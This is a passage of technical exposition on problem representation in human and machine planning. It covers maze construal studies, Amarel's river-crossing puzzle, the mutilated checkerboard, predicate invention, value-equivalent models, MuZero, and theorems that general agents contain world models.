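In the example maze, a planner of this kind would notice the wall when it first tried to go right, and would never notice the other six obstacles. If the first route it imagined happened to go straight up, it would not notice the wall either, and would still reach the goal in 10 steps. Two people with the same task and the same information could therefore form different construals. In 40 randomly generated mazes, this method included fewer obstacles on average than value-guided construal.

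Chen and colleagues reanalysed the data from Ho's mazes. For recall in the critical mazes, their model's predictions correlated with people's answers at 0.95, against 0.93 for value-guided construal. This comparison can't be used to choose between the models, because their predictions also correlated with each other at 0.95. Both accounts fit the critical obstacles, since someone who considers the route through the lower right will encounter whatever blocks it. The gap was wider for the obstacles people uncovered with the mouse, at 0.88 against 0.65 in one set of mazes and 0.95 against 0.74 in the other. But hiding the obstacles forces people to discover the maze piece by piece, which favours a model that works that way.

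In a better test, people predicted which of five buckets a ball would land in after falling through a set of obstacles. Chen and colleagues arranged some scenes so that the ball was certain to hit a particular obstacle but would have landed in the same bucket without it. In other scenes, the ball had about an even chance of hitting an obstacle that would change where it landed. Value-guided construal predicts that people will remember the second kind of obstacle and ignore the first. The 50 participants tended to do the reverse. Their recall correlated at −0.65 with the predictions of value-guided construal and at 0.84 with those of the just-in-time model.

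This brings back a possibility that Ho and colleagues had tried to rule out, that people notice obstacles as a by-product of imagining what will happen. In the just-in-time model, though, each obstacle added to the construal also changes what the person imagines next, so noticing is more than a by-product. Findings about falling balls may not apply to mazes, where people choose the route themselves. Both tasks also leave the whole scene in view or easy to uncover, whereas someone planning from memory cannot look ahead in the same way.

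Chen and colleagues also used the falling-ball task to test whether people retain details they do not need. They added a pair of teleporters to the scene. A ball that touches the entrance reappears at the exit, but a ball that touches the exit falls straight through. Swapping the two barely alters how the scene looks, but it changes which obstacles the ball hits. People picked the correct position 69% of the time for obstacles the ball hit, but did no better than chance for obstacles it missed, including ones that other participants remembered when the teleporters were swapped. This is hard to reconcile with a fixed ontology in which people represent every obstacle equally well and use only some of them. However, people may have held the other positions briefly and lost them before the test.

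### Getting stuck with a construal

So far, each maze has been treated as a new problem, but outside the laboratory people reuse construals that worked before. In *Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning*, Ho, Cohen and Griffiths (2023) propose that people avoid both the effort of representing details and the effort of switching to another representation. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), Ho gives the example of walking across a city and coming to a large building. A walker can treat the building as a solid obstacle or as a network of rooms and corridors that might offer a way through. Treating it as an obstacle is usually good enough, so people stop considering the alternative.

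To test this, Ho, Cohen and Griffiths used mazes made of blocks with notches in them. At first the notches were no help, so people did well to treat each block as solid. In later mazes the notches provided shortcuts, but people tended to keep treating the blocks as solid even when looking more closely would have helped. Across two studies, with 377 and 294 adults, a model with both costs explained people's good routes, their bad ones and their reaction times.

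Psychologists call this kind of mistake functional fixedness. It limits how closely a person's ontology fits the task, since the construal they use now depends partly on the tasks they did before. In the burning kitchen, someone who has just spent an hour cleaning the window might be slower than a visitor to see it as a way out. With the notches, people also had to choose how finely to represent a single object, which goes a little beyond choosing which objects to include. But both descriptions of a block were visible on the screen, so this is still closer to selection than to construction.

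### Inferring what someone wants

Someone who runs past the fire blanket in a burning kitchen may want to put the fire out as much as anyone else, but may have left the blanket out of their construal. This is a problem for any method that infers what people want from what they do. Inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method of this kind, usually assumes that a person knows how the world works and acts almost optimally, and then looks for the rewards that would make their behaviour sensible. If the person overlooked something, the method may attribute the resulting behaviour to a preference.

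In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) study this with simulated drivers on a grid. A driver gains 100 points for reaching the destination, loses 10 for hitting a traffic cone, and loses 100 for hitting a parked car, which also ends the trip. Ice itself carries no penalty, but a car on ice slides sideways with probability 0.4. Each driver chooses a construal based on its value of representation plus a bias towards or against noticing certain kinds of object. For instance, a driver from southern California may have learned to attend less to ice than one from North Dakota.

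Suppose a driver's bias against noticing ice adds 10 points to the usual charge of 1 for each patch noticed, making the total charge 11. Ice between two cones causes an average loss of 0.4 × 10 = 4 points, so this driver will generally ignore it. Ice between two parked cars causes an average loss of about 80, since a driver who crashes loses 100 points and up to 100 more at the destination, so the driver will notice that patch and avoid it. If the bias is 100 points, they will ignore both. In one of the simulated scenes, drivers with the smaller bias drove over one patch and avoided another, while drivers with the larger bias drove over both and risked hitting the parked cars.

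An observer who assumes the driver saw all the ice has to find another reason why the driver crossed it, such as liking ice. Banerjee and colleagues gave inverse reinforcement learning the true rewards and let it add a reward for driving on ice, along with some randomness in the driver's choices. The method still could not reproduce the driver's behaviour. The original driver crossed two icy patches between cones about equally often. The fitted driver crossed the first, mostly avoided the second, moved more erratically, and sometimes failed to reach the destination. No reward the method could add made the fitted driver treat ice as ordinary road, as the original driver did.

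Attention-aware inverse planning instead treats the rewards as known and estimates the biases that make the observed behaviour most likely, allowing for every construal the driver might have used. In a test on 1,000 simulated drivers, it recovered biases about ice and cones well but did worse for parked cars, because overlooking one has such bad consequences that drivers noticed them whatever their bias. Banerjee and colleagues then applied the method to ten scenes from Waymo's recordings of real traffic, where they could recover simulated drivers' biases from about 12 minutes of driving per driver.

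The researchers have yet to try the method on human drivers, and it requires the rewards to be known in advance. In practice, an observer would often have to work out both what a person wants and what they noticed, and either could explain the same action. The method also assumes that a driver keeps the same construal for a whole trip, whereas Chen and colleagues found evidence that people add to theirs as they go.

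## Changing how a problem is represented

In the maze experiments, people chose which obstacles to keep in mind but did not change the experimenters' grid, moves or blue shapes. Some problems need a change of representation, which means restating the problem in terms that make it easier to solve and that may not appear in the original. Researchers have studied representation change for decades with two small puzzles, one about crossing a river and one about covering a board with dominoes.

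### Missionaries and cannibals

In *On Representations of Problems of Reasoning about Actions* (1968), the computer scientist Saul Amarel restated a puzzle five times, each time making it easier for a program to solve. In the puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals want to cross a river in a boat that holds two people. If the cannibals ever outnumber the missionaries on a bank or in the boat, they eat them.

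The first formal version names every person and records whether they are on the left bank, on the right bank or in the boat. With at most two people in the boat, there are 992 combinations, and most of them only describe people getting in and out. Amarel removed those by proving that the rule about the boat is redundant, because the boat is always safe if both banks are safe before and after a crossing. This is obvious with a boat for two, which can't hold a missionary and the two cannibals needed to outnumber him, but the proof covers boats of any size. A program can then treat a whole crossing as one action and record only which bank each of the six people and the boat is on, which gives 2⁷ = 128 states.

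The rules never depend on which missionary is where, so the next version drops the names. It records how many missionaries and how many cannibals are on the left bank, and whether the boat is there, which makes 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 states. This is a state abstraction, which groups situations and treats those in the same group as identical. For example, "two missionaries, one cannibal and the boat on the left" stands for nine of the earlier states, because there are three ways to pick the two missionaries and three to pick the cannibal. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, gives the totals for both versions in *Notes on the Missionaries and Cannibals* (1978), and was sure that the first programmer to tackle the puzzle started with the counts.

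Many of the 32 states are fatal. Both banks are safe only when all the missionaries are on the same bank, or when each bank has equal numbers of missionaries and cannibals. Four arrangements have all the missionaries on the left, four have them all on the right, and two have missionaries on both banks, equal in number to the cannibals on each. The boat can be on either bank in each of these ten arrangements, so there are 20 legal states.

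| What the program records | Possible states |
|---|---|
| Where each person is, including in the boat, and the boat's bank | 992 |
| Each person's bank and the boat's bank | 128 |
| Numbers on the left bank and the boat's bank | 32 |
| The same, without the fatal states | 20 |

Any search program can handle 20 states. The shortest solution takes 11 crossings, and this is one of four that are equally short:

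| Crossing | In the boat | Missionaries left on the starting bank | Cannibals left on the starting bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, over | 2 cannibals | 3 | 1 |
| 2, back | 1 cannibal | 3 | 2 |
| 3, over | 2 cannibals | 3 | 0 |
| 4, back | 1 cannibal | 3 | 1 |
| 5, over | 2 missionaries | 1 | 1 |
| 6, back | 1 missionary, 1 cannibal | 2 | 2 |
| 7, over | 2 missionaries | 0 | 2 |
| 8, back | 1 cannibal | 0 | 3 |
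| 9, over | 2 cannibals | 0 | 1 |
| 10, back | 1 cannibal | 0 | 2 |
| 11, over | 2 cannibals | 0 | 0 |

The list of passengers on each crossing is the same read from the top or from the bottom. Amarel proved that this symmetry holds for the whole puzzle. If you reverse any legal crossing and swap the two banks, you get another legal crossing. A program can therefore search five crossings forward from the start, mirror what it has found, and look for a single crossing that joins the two halves. With two options at every step, searching 5 levels deep instead of 11 would mean 32 paths instead of 2,048. The saving is smaller in this puzzle because most states offer only one sensible move.

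People tend to get stuck at the sixth crossing, which brings a missionary and a cannibal back. It looks like a step in the wrong direction, but it is the only legal move that does not undo the fifth. Amarel's next representation makes it easier to see why this move is needed. He drew the states as points on a grid, with the number of missionaries on the left bank along one axis and the number of cannibals there along the other. The legal points form a Z. One bar has all the missionaries on the left bank, the other has none of them there, and the diagonal has equal numbers of missionaries and cannibals.

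The solution slides along the first bar, jumps to the diagonal, then jumps to the second bar and slides along that. After the first jump, someone has to bring the boat back, and only an equal number of missionaries and cannibals can do so without leaving the diagonal. Amarel reported that, in his experience, people solved the puzzle much more easily in this form, but he did not run an experiment.

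The grid also shows which larger versions have a solution. Suppose there are N missionaries, N cannibals and a boat for k people. If k is at least four, any number can cross, because the boat can repeatedly take two of each over and bring one of each back, moving along the diagonal. With a smaller boat, the first jump can carry k missionaries, and one then comes back with a cannibal, leaving N − k + 1 missionaries on the starting bank. The second jump has to take all of them at once, so k must be at least (N + 1)/2. Five of each therefore cannot cross with a boat for two.

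Amarel's last version turns these slides and jumps into single moves. In one example, nine missionaries and one cannibal on the left have to change places with eight cannibals on the right, using a boat for four. Recording only numbers would give 200 states. The last version has at most nine, and the program finds three plans, of 15, 21 and 27 crossings. The shortest consists of three of the new moves.

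Going from names to numbers is close to selection, because the puzzle already mentions outnumbering. The diagonal and the moves along it seem closer to construction, because they appear nowhere in the puzzle. Amarel came up with them by studying how solutions moved through the earlier representations.

### The mutilated checkerboard

The second puzzle uses an 8 × 8 board with two diagonally opposite corners removed, which leaves 62 squares. Can 31 dominoes cover them if each covers two adjacent squares?

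Most people start by trying arrangements, but each failure rules out only one. An intact 8 × 8 board has 12,988,816 domino coverings, and a 10 × 10 board has about 259 billion. Checking every possibility is hopeless for a person even on the smaller board. A computer can do it there, but the approach soon becomes impractical as boards grow.

Colouring the squares shows that dominoes cannot cover the damaged board. Opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Each domino covers one square of each colour, so 31 dominoes would need 31 of each. The colours also account for why any attempt that places 30 dominoes leaves two squares that are not next to each other. Those dominoes cover 30 squares of each colour, so the two left over have the same colour.

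Colour is a very good abstraction for this question because one yes-or-no variable, whether the two removed squares have the same colour, gives the right answer for every pair. There are 2,016 ways to remove two squares from a full board. In 992 of them the squares have the same colour and no covering exists. In the other 1,024 a covering always exists, as Ralph Gomory proved using a closed path that visits every square. Removing two squares of different colours cuts the path into stretches of even length, which dominoes can fill.

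When more than two squares are missing from a chessboard, counting the colours of the remaining squares does not always settle whether dominoes can cover it. If the missing squares are the two neighbours of one corner and two squares of the corner's colour from elsewhere, the colours balance, but no domino can cover the corner. So a representation that works perfectly for one task can mislead a solver on a task that looks almost the same.

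Shmuel Winograd found another proof for the original puzzle, which counts dominoes by direction. The top row has seven squares, and the dominoes lying within it cover an even number of them, so an odd number of dominoes must stick down into the second row. That leaves an odd number of the second row's eight squares uncovered, so an odd number must stick down into the third, and so on. An odd number of upright dominoes crosses each of the seven boundaries between rows, so the total number of upright dominoes is odd. The same argument applied to columns gives an odd number of horizontal dominoes. The total number of dominoes would therefore be even, but covering the board takes 31. Both proofs depend on odd and even numbers, but someone could find Winograd's without thinking about the colour of a square.

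McCarthy proposed the puzzle in 1964 as a challenge for theorem-proving programs and stated it in logic without mentioning colours. Stefan Dantchev and Søren Riis later proved that resolution, a standard method of automated proof, needs exponentially many steps on this version as the board grows. Short proofs exist if the method can introduce extra variables. In *Creative Solutions to Problems*, McCarthy (1999) used the puzzle to illustrate a definition of creativity, by which a solution is creative if it involves concepts found neither in the statement of the problem nor in the general knowledge surrounding it. The definition covers only the solution itself, not how the solver reached it.

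### How people find the right representation

On a coloured board, a solver only has to select a feature that is already there, but on a blank one they have to supply it. Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon compared these situations in 1990 by giving people four versions of the board: one blank, one with black and pink squares, one with the words "black" and "pink" written in the squares, and one with "bread" and "butter". The experimenters gave hints to people who were stuck.

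People with the bread-and-butter board solved the puzzle about twice as fast as those with the blank board, and needed fewer hints. The other two groups came in between. One graduate student worked on the blank-board version for 18 hours and filled 61 pages of a notebook without solving it.

The words "bread" and "butter" helped more than actual colours. People expect a checkerboard to have two colours and can easily take them for decoration, whereas the words have no obvious reason to be there and naturally go together as a pair. The result suggests that people can have the right variable in front of them and still fail to select it.

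The blank board is an imperfect test of construction, because nearly everyone has seen a chessboard and could remember the pattern. In *When the Solution Is on the Doorstep* (2019), Merim Bilalić and colleagues found that chess experts did better on the puzzle than other people but had a weaker "Aha!" experience. This is what one would expect if the experts already knew the idea and the others had to work it out.

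Kaplan and Simon explained such results as a search on two levels. A person searches for a solution within one representation and, if that doesn't seem to be working, searches for another representation. Four rules of thumb guide this second search: try a switch, notice invariants, form hypotheses and compare alternatives. An invariant is something that stays the same across attempts, such as every domino covering one black square and one pink square. People who solved the puzzle quickly tended to notice this earlier and noticed a wider range of invariants.

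Wolf, Beskin and Dietrich (1995), in *Does Meta-space Theory Explain Insight?*, objected that no result could contradict this theory. If someone solves a problem in a surprising way, a researcher can always add another representation or rule of thumb to explain it. Even a theory in which people never change representation would fit, because it can be described as a search among representations with only one option. Wolf and colleagues wanted to keep the finding about invariants and drop the rest. They suggested that noticing the mismatch of colours might matter more than adopting any particular representation. In that case, people who had not noticed it should struggle even when told which representation to use.

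The objection is fair to raise against the two-level search, which describes what has to happen without predicting which representation anyone will try next. The work on invariants does make predictions. One is that making the alternation stand out will speed people up, and the four boards are a reasonable test of it. Kaplan and Simon accepted that people cannot search all possible representations, and that researchers still had to discover how people narrow the search.

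### Getting programs to do it

Amarel thought that programs of the 1960s could already manage the step from names to numbers, and that a program to look for symmetries would soon be possible. But he knew of very little work on how to mechanise the choice of a representation's basic elements. He also wondered whether the grid would help a machine or only people looking at it.

In his 1978 notes, McCarthy also warned that a program that starts from the counts has skipped the difficult part. He wanted one that reads the puzzle in English and arrives at the counts on its own. He asked whether the translation into logic included an idea of how to solve the problem, and whether an ordinary problem solver could use the result. He concluded that his own translation failed on both points. Lowry (1992), in *Proceedings of the Workshop on Change of Representation and Problem Reformulation*, observed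 that AI systems were still usually limited to representations their programmers had built in.

Progress has been slow partly because there are so many representations to choose from. The 20 legal states of the river puzzle can be grouped in more than 51 trillion ways, and that figure leaves out changes such as treating several crossings as one move. Trying out these groupings would take a program far longer than the 20-state search they were meant to make easier. McCarthy (1976), in *Finite State Search Problems*, made the same point about a class of problems that efficient methods might solve, saying that putting a problem into the required form would often be harder than solving it afterwards.

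In 1980, Richard Korf explicitly treated changing a representation as a search. Some steps in his framework rearrange the information in a problem without losing any, and others discard some of it, as Amarel did when he dropped the names. A series of small steps can add up to a large change, but Korf gave little guidance on which step to take. In *Reformation from State Space to Reduction Space* (1989), Patricia Riddle separated making such changes from finding out which ones help and why. Riddle's method was to analyse one example and derive a representation for its whole class of problems, using the kinds of change that Amarel had described.

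Planning researchers found a more restricted version of the problem that programs could solve. Craig Knoblock's ALPINE, from the early 1990s, selects which details of a planning problem to ignore at first. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With three disks there are 27 states. If only the largest disk is considered, there are three states and the plan is a single move. Adding the middle disk gives nine states and a plan of three moves, and adding the smallest gives the full plan of seven. ALPINE finds this order by computing which actions can affect which conditions, so that planning for the smaller disks never changes the plan for the largest. At each stage, ALPINE selects its variables from the original description.

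### Inventing predicates and building libraries

A predicate is a property or relation that is either true or false of something, such as "the gripper is holding the cup". In predicate invention, a program introduces a predicate that its data did not contain. Suppose a program knows who everyone's mother and father are, and has to define "great-grandparent". Without a new predicate, it needs eight rules, one for each combination of mothers and fathers over three generations. But it can invent a predicate that is true of both mothers and fathers, without being told that people call this "parent". It then needs two rules to define the new predicate and one more to define "great-grandparent".

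The invented predicate is worth defining because the program uses it more than once. Library learning applies the same idea across many tasks. DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021, writes small programs to solve a set of tasks, looks for code that the solutions share, and adds it to its library as named functions. It then uses the larger library on the unsolved tasks, and trains a neural network to predict which parts of the library a new task will need.

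DreamCoder adds a piece of code to its library if that makes the library and the solutions shorter overall. For example, a ten-symbol piece that occurs in six solutions takes up 60 symbols. Storing it once and replacing each occurrence with a one-symbol name takes only 16. If the piece occurred in just one solution, storing it would take 11 symbols instead of 10, so DreamCoder wouldn't store it. In one case, it learned a function for finding the largest number in a list, used that to build one for finding the nth largest, and used that to sort lists. Ellis and colleagues estimated that finding the same sorting program by brute force in the original language would have taken more than 10⁷² years.

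A system like this would benefit from keeping the colouring of a chessboard, because it solves other puzzles too. For example, it shows that a knight cannot start in one corner, visit every square once and finish in the opposite corner. Each move takes the knight to a square of the other colour, so after the 63 moves it needs, it would be on the other colour from the one it started on, but opposite corners have the same colour. A variable that helped with only one puzzle would never be added to the library. Library learning therefore produces ontologies for families of tasks, and reusing a concept already in the library is selection. People's ad hoc categories become familiar with practice in much the same way.

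Planning speed can be a better guide than shortness. In 2023, Tom Silver, Rohan Chitnis and colleagues chose predicates for robot planning by how quickly a planner could solve problems with them. Their program generates many candidate predicates from a few basic ones, adds them one at a time, and keeps those that most reduce an estimate of planning time on a set of demonstrated tasks. In four simulated robotics settings, the resulting predicates let the planner solve new tasks quickly, and the method did better than six alternatives. Like value-guided construal, it judges a representation by the plans it leads to, but it can add variables as well as leave things out.

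In VisualPredicator (2025), Yichao Liang, Nishanth Kumar and colleagues get candidate predicates from a model trained on images and text. Their simulated robot starts with a few predicates and tries to carry out its plans. When an action works in some situations and fails in others, the system prompts the model to generate new predicates that distinguish them. These predicates are short programs that can query a vision-language model about the camera image. The system tests them against the robot's experience and keeps a small set that supports good planning. Across five simulated robotics settings, this approach learned from less experience than hierarchical reinforcement learning and performed better than the comparison methods on tasks unlike those it had practised.

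The pretrained model makes the search manageable by suggesting distinctions that people have found worth describing and leaving out nearly all the others. This also makes it harder to say whether the system has constructed anything. A predicate such as "the jug is under the spout" would be new to the planner and necessary for its plan, but the pretrained model's training data very likely included many examples of jugs and spouts.

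## Learned planning models and what they leave out

VisualPredicator represents its variables as short programs that a person can read. A neural network that learns to plan can also acquire variables that nobody proposed or named. These variables depend largely on what its training rewards, so a network trained for one task may leave out things that another task needs.

### Grouping states

One example is a robot in a corridor with three positions. A key hangs on a hook at the left end, a lamp stands in the middle, and a locked door is at the right end. The robot can step left, step right, grab the key, flip the lamp's switch or unlock the door. An action does nothing if the robot is in the wrong place for it. Unlocking the door returns the key to its hook. The robot either holds the key or doesn't, and the lamp is on or off, so there are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 states.

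If the robot scores a point each time it unlocks the door, it can ignore the lamp. The 12 states then form 6 groups, one for each combination of position and key. If it instead scores a point each time it turns the lamp on, it can ignore the key and needs a different 6 groups, one for each combination of position and lamp. A robot that does both jobs needs all 12 states, because merging any two would hide something that one of the jobs depends on.

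A state abstraction like this is safe to plan with if it is a bisimulation, meaning that for each action, any two states in the same group have the same expected reward and the same probability of leading to each group. For example, the two states in which the robot is at the door with the key can be grouped together because unlocking scores a point whether the lamp is on or off, and stepping left takes the robot to the middle with the key in both cases. If the lock worked only when the lamp was on, the same action would give different rewards in the two states, and the robot would have to put them in separate groups.

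A program can find the coarsest bisimulation by starting with too few groups and splitting them. For the door task, it first separates the states in which unlocking scores a point from all the others. It then splits off the states one action away from that group, in which the robot is in the middle, holding the key. It works backwards in the same way through the left end with the key, the left end without it, and the middle without it. These five splits, none of which depends on the lamp, produce six groups, and no action distinguishes two states in the same group.

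### Getting only the values right

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a weaker requirement. Many planning programs work by repeatedly updating an estimate of how good each state is. Given a policy π, which is a rule for choosing actions, and a function v that assigns a number to each state, one update is

(T_π v)(s) = the average of r + γ·v(s′)

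Here r is the reward for the action that π picks in state s, s′ is the next state, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts future rewards. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same update for every combination of a policy and a function from those sets.

A value-equivalent model can be badly wrong about what will happen. Suppose a robot steps from the middle of a slippery floor and slides to the left end or the right end with equal probability, but the model predicts that it will stay in the middle. If the function assigns 0 to the left end, 5 to the middle and 10 to the right end, the true average and the model's are both 5. The mistake shows up with a function that assigns 10 to both ends and 0 to the middle, because the true average is 10 and the model's is 0.

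Adding policies and functions therefore rules out more and more models, until only the true one is left. A full table of the robot's world has 60 rows, one for each combination of 12 states and 5 actions. Each row contains 12 probabilities that must add up to 1, so 11 of them are free, which makes 660 free numbers. Grimm and colleagues show that at most |S|(|S||A| − mk) numbers stay free, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, m is the number of independent policies and k is the number of independent functions. Five policies are enough to cover every action, so m = 5. Functions of position and key alone need k = 6, which leaves up to 360 numbers free, while k = 12 leaves none.

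The choice of what to model matters when a network is too small to model everything. The usual way to fit a model is to make the observed transitions as probable as possible under it. Grimm and colleagues proved that this method can miss a value-equivalent model even when the network could have represented one.

A sequel, *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), requires a model to give the right long-run value for each policy in a set, instead of the right single update. Many models then qualify even if the set includes every possible policy, and planning with any of them produces a policy that is optimal in the real world. If part of the state has no effect on value, the model can predict anything about it. In the door task, planning with a model in which the lamp switches on and off at random works as well as planning with an accurate one.

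The guarantee covers only the original reward. If the robot is later rewarded for turning the lamp on, this model can't be used to plan for that. People who left an obstacle out of their construal of a maze could look at the maze again, but a model that never learned how the lamp works has to learn that first.

### MuZero

The best-known program built on this idea is DeepMind's MuZero. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues introduced it in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), which *Nature* published in 2020. MuZero's predecessor, AlphaZero, planned with a perfect simulator of each board game. MuZero has to learn a substitute, made up of three functions.

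| Function | Input | Output | Training target for the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | past observations, such as Go boards or Atari screens | a hidden state | none |
| Dynamics | a hidden state and a possible action | the next hidden state and a reward | none for the hidden state; the reward the game actually gave |
| Prediction | a hidden state | a policy and a value | the moves that the search favoured; how well the game went afterwards |

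To choose a move, MuZero first converts its observations into a hidden state. It then explores possible continuations by repeatedly applying the dynamics function, without using or generating any further boards or screens. The predicted policy guides which moves it tries, and the predicted value is used to judge the resulting states. MuZero ran 800 of these simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games.

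For training, MuZero takes a stretch of a game it has already played, encodes the first position, and applies the dynamics function five times with the moves that were really made. At each step it compares its three predictions with their targets:

loss = Σ (reward error + value error + policy error), summed over the steps, plus a penalty on large weights

The value is trained to predict the final result in board games, and in Atari the score over the next few steps plus the search's estimate of the score after that.

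Nothing in this loss compares the hidden state with the board. You could scramble every hidden state in some reversible way and change the other functions to unscramble it first, and the predictions and errors would stay the same. The hidden state can also merge positions that differ only in ways that never affect the predictions. As Schrittwieser and colleagues point out, MuZero can therefore develop its own rules for the game, as long as they help it plan accurately.

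MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go, without being given the rules. It beat the previous best program, R2D2, on 42 of 57 Atari games. In Go, its model still performed well in searches of 10 seconds per move, although it had trained with searches of about a tenth of a second.

MuZero constructs its variables in the sense that it learns them by training on the game rather than getting them from a programmer. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and each trained network uses the same three functions for every position. MuZero is therefore better evidence that a task can shape an ontology during learning than that one system can switch ontologies between tasks.

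### What MuZero's model gets right and wrong

*Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021) mapped the hidden states of trained agents into three dimensions. In the true state space, states with high and low values often lay side by side. The network instead placed states close together if the agent could easily get from one to the other. The hidden states that the dynamics function predicted for a sequence of actions also drifted away from those obtained by encoding the real observations along the way, even though both described the same events.

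Drift would not matter if the values stayed accurate. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested whether they did, using 80 agents trained on three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and playing the Atari game Breakout. The models predicted the rewards from the agents' own behaviour almost perfectly over short horizons, but the errors grew as the horizon approached the 5 or 10 steps used in training. So the models were not fully value equivalent even for the policy that produced their training data.

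The learned models were less accurate for unfamiliar behaviour. He and colleagues listed every possible sequence of 8 actions for the pole task and of 4 for the other two, and compared the predicted rewards with the real ones. The error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training were also poor at evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later.

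He and colleagues then tested whether the models could support planning from scratch. They removed the learned policy that normally guides which actions the search tries, and replaced the value predictions with random play inside the model. Planning then failed completely for the spacecraft and Breakout. It worked to some extent for the pole, though much less well than the same search with the true dynamics. With the learned policy restored, planning improved on that policy in the pole and spacecraft tasks but not in Breakout. He and colleagues conclude that the learned policy both speeds up the search and steers it towards actions for which the model is accurate.

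MuZero's model therefore leaves out more than value equivalence allows. It omits details that have no effect on the score, and also much of what would happen if the agent behaved differently. That is a serious gap when the agent is given a new task, because it may need to do things it had no reason to do before.

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) gave MuZero agents a decoder, a network trained to reconstruct the observation from the hidden state. They tested it on 9 × 9 Go, the board game Gomoku and three Atari games. The reconstructed boards were accurate after a few imagined moves but blurry by the twentieth. The Atari reconstructions were worse, as the decoder sometimes lost the ball in Breakout even with no imagined moves and blurred the ghosts in Ms. Pacman.

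Guei and colleagues trained the decoder together with the rest of the network, so training pushed the hidden states to contain the picture. Their result therefore does not show that an ordinary MuZero represents the board. The right test would be to fit a probe to an ordinary MuZero after training. The experiment does show that a network can keep enough information to draw the board without playing worse. Agents with the decoder were rated 1,089 in Go and 1,049 in Gomoku, against 1,000 for the same design without it. The Atari results were mixed.

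Other researchers have added training targets to make hidden states more generally useful. One common addition trains the network to bring its predicted hidden state closer to the one it computes from the real next observation. Other programs, including Dreamer, learn by predicting the observations themselves. He and colleagues suggest that richer targets might help a model generalise from little data, though the model would then represent more than the task needs.

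Zhu goes further, arguing that a generalist agent should learn reusable knowledge about objects and physics instead of a separate model for every task. In the notation of Zhu's overview, the network that compresses the agent's history into a latent state does not receive the task as an input, and the task affects only the reward and the choice of action. That amounts to a fixed ontology by design, although Zhu also allows different models to represent different parts of the world at different levels of abstraction.

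### Reading a world model off an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues prove that sufficiently general agents cannot leave much out of their world models, which seems to conflict with the example of MuZero. Their theorem assumes a world with finitely many states, at least two actions, and transition probabilities that never change, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the state it is in, receives a goal, and chooses its actions without randomness.

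A goal is a sequence of subgoals, each of which the agent must reach now, at the next step or eventually. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals it contains. A goal can also consist of several alternative sequences, in which case the agent succeeds by completing any one of them. The agent counts as competent if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

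Suppose the robot's attempts to grab the key succeed half the time, but an observer doesn't know this. To extract the probability, the observer offers the robot a choice between aiming for at most k successes in its next 25 attempts and aiming for more than k. Each option requires a different first action, so the robot's first move reveals its choice. The robot has no deadline and can always return to the hook for another attempt, so its best chance of meeting either goal depends only on the odds of grabbing the key. The table shows what a robot with δ = 0.2 can choose.

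| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Choices open to the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21% | 79% | more than k |
| 11 | 35% | 65% | more than k |
| 12 | 50% | 50% | either |
| 13 | 65% | 35% | at most k |
| 14 | 79% | 21% | at most k |

As the observer raises k, the robot must switch at k = 12 or k = 13. Dividing that number by 25 gives an estimate of 0.48 or 0.52, while the true value is 0.5.

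Each attempt adds two subgoals, making the attempt and getting the specified result, and the first action adds one more, so 25 attempts make a goal of depth 51. At that depth, the error bound given earlier, √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))), is 0.1 for P = 0.5 and a perfect agent. The robot in the table does better than the bound because the proof uses Chebyshev's inequality, which is conservative because it holds for any distribution with the same mean and spread.

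Deeper goals can make up for an agent's lack of competence. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate has δ = 0.9, and the bound is still 0.1 if the goals have a depth of 501. But for a rare event with P = 0.01, the bound for a perfect agent at depth 51 is about 0.02, twice the probability itself. So even a very capable agent may not need to model events that hardly ever happen.

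Richens and colleagues tried a simpler version of the procedure on agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. At a goal depth of 100, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.156 to 0.032 as the agents' experience grew from 500 steps to 10,000. The method worked even though all the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about competence. But these agents planned with an explicit model they had learned, so the experiment tests whether an observer can recover a model from behaviour. It provides little evidence about whether agents built without a model would acquire one.

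The theorem and the work on value equivalence are compatible. MuZero's network for Go is only used to win at Go, whereas the theorem assumes an agent competent at goals about every state and transition. A robot that only ever has to unlock the door can ignore the lamp, but it will fail if asked to finish with the lamp on. This fits the finding that a model has to satisfy more requirements as the set of functions grows, until it has to match the whole world.

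Richens and colleagues also prove that long-term goals are essential. A myopic agent, which only has to produce a result with its next action, needs to know which action is best but not how likely it is to work. If every action had the same chance of producing the result, any choice would be optimal, whether that chance was 1% or 99%. An observer could learn nothing about the probabilities from such an agent's choices.

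### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* drops the assumptions that the agent is deterministic and sees the state. An agent that chooses at random between two alternatives always gets at least half the best possible success rate, but nothing can be learned from its choices, so the proof requires δ to be below one half. The bound is also looser, at about 0.18 instead of 0.1 for P = 0.5, δ = 0 and 25 attempts.

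The paper also uses simpler goals, which compare a run of successes with a run of failures. Suppose a robot prefers aiming for three failed grabs in a row to aiming for one successful grab, but prefers aiming for one success to aiming for four failures in a row. If it is choosing optimally, the probability P of a successful grab must be between about 0.28, where P = (1 − P)⁴, and 0.32, where P = (1 − P)³. With enough comparisons like this, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n, apart from a logarithmic factor.

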